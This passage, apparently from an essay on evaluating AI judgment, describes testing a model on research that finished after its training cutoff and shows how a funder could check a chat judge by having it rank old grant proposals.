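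The other check that Bowkis and colleagues propose uses research that people completed after a model's training data ended. Researchers could give an AI the early notes and drafts from such a project and see how well it continues the work compared with the original researchers. A real project contains many decisions that had no clear answer at the time, such as which experiment to run next. Later events often show which choices were good, though they may not show whether a rejected option would have been better.

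The funder could adapt this check to the chat judge. She could collect old proposals for projects whose main results appeared after the judge's training data ended, and see whether it ranks the successful ones higher. This test would be much closer to her real use than school mathematics. The sample would leave out unfunded proposals, and the judge's training data may include early results from some projects. She could mostly avoid the problem of early results by testing an older judge, which would also give her more finished projects, but she doesn't intend to rely on that judge.
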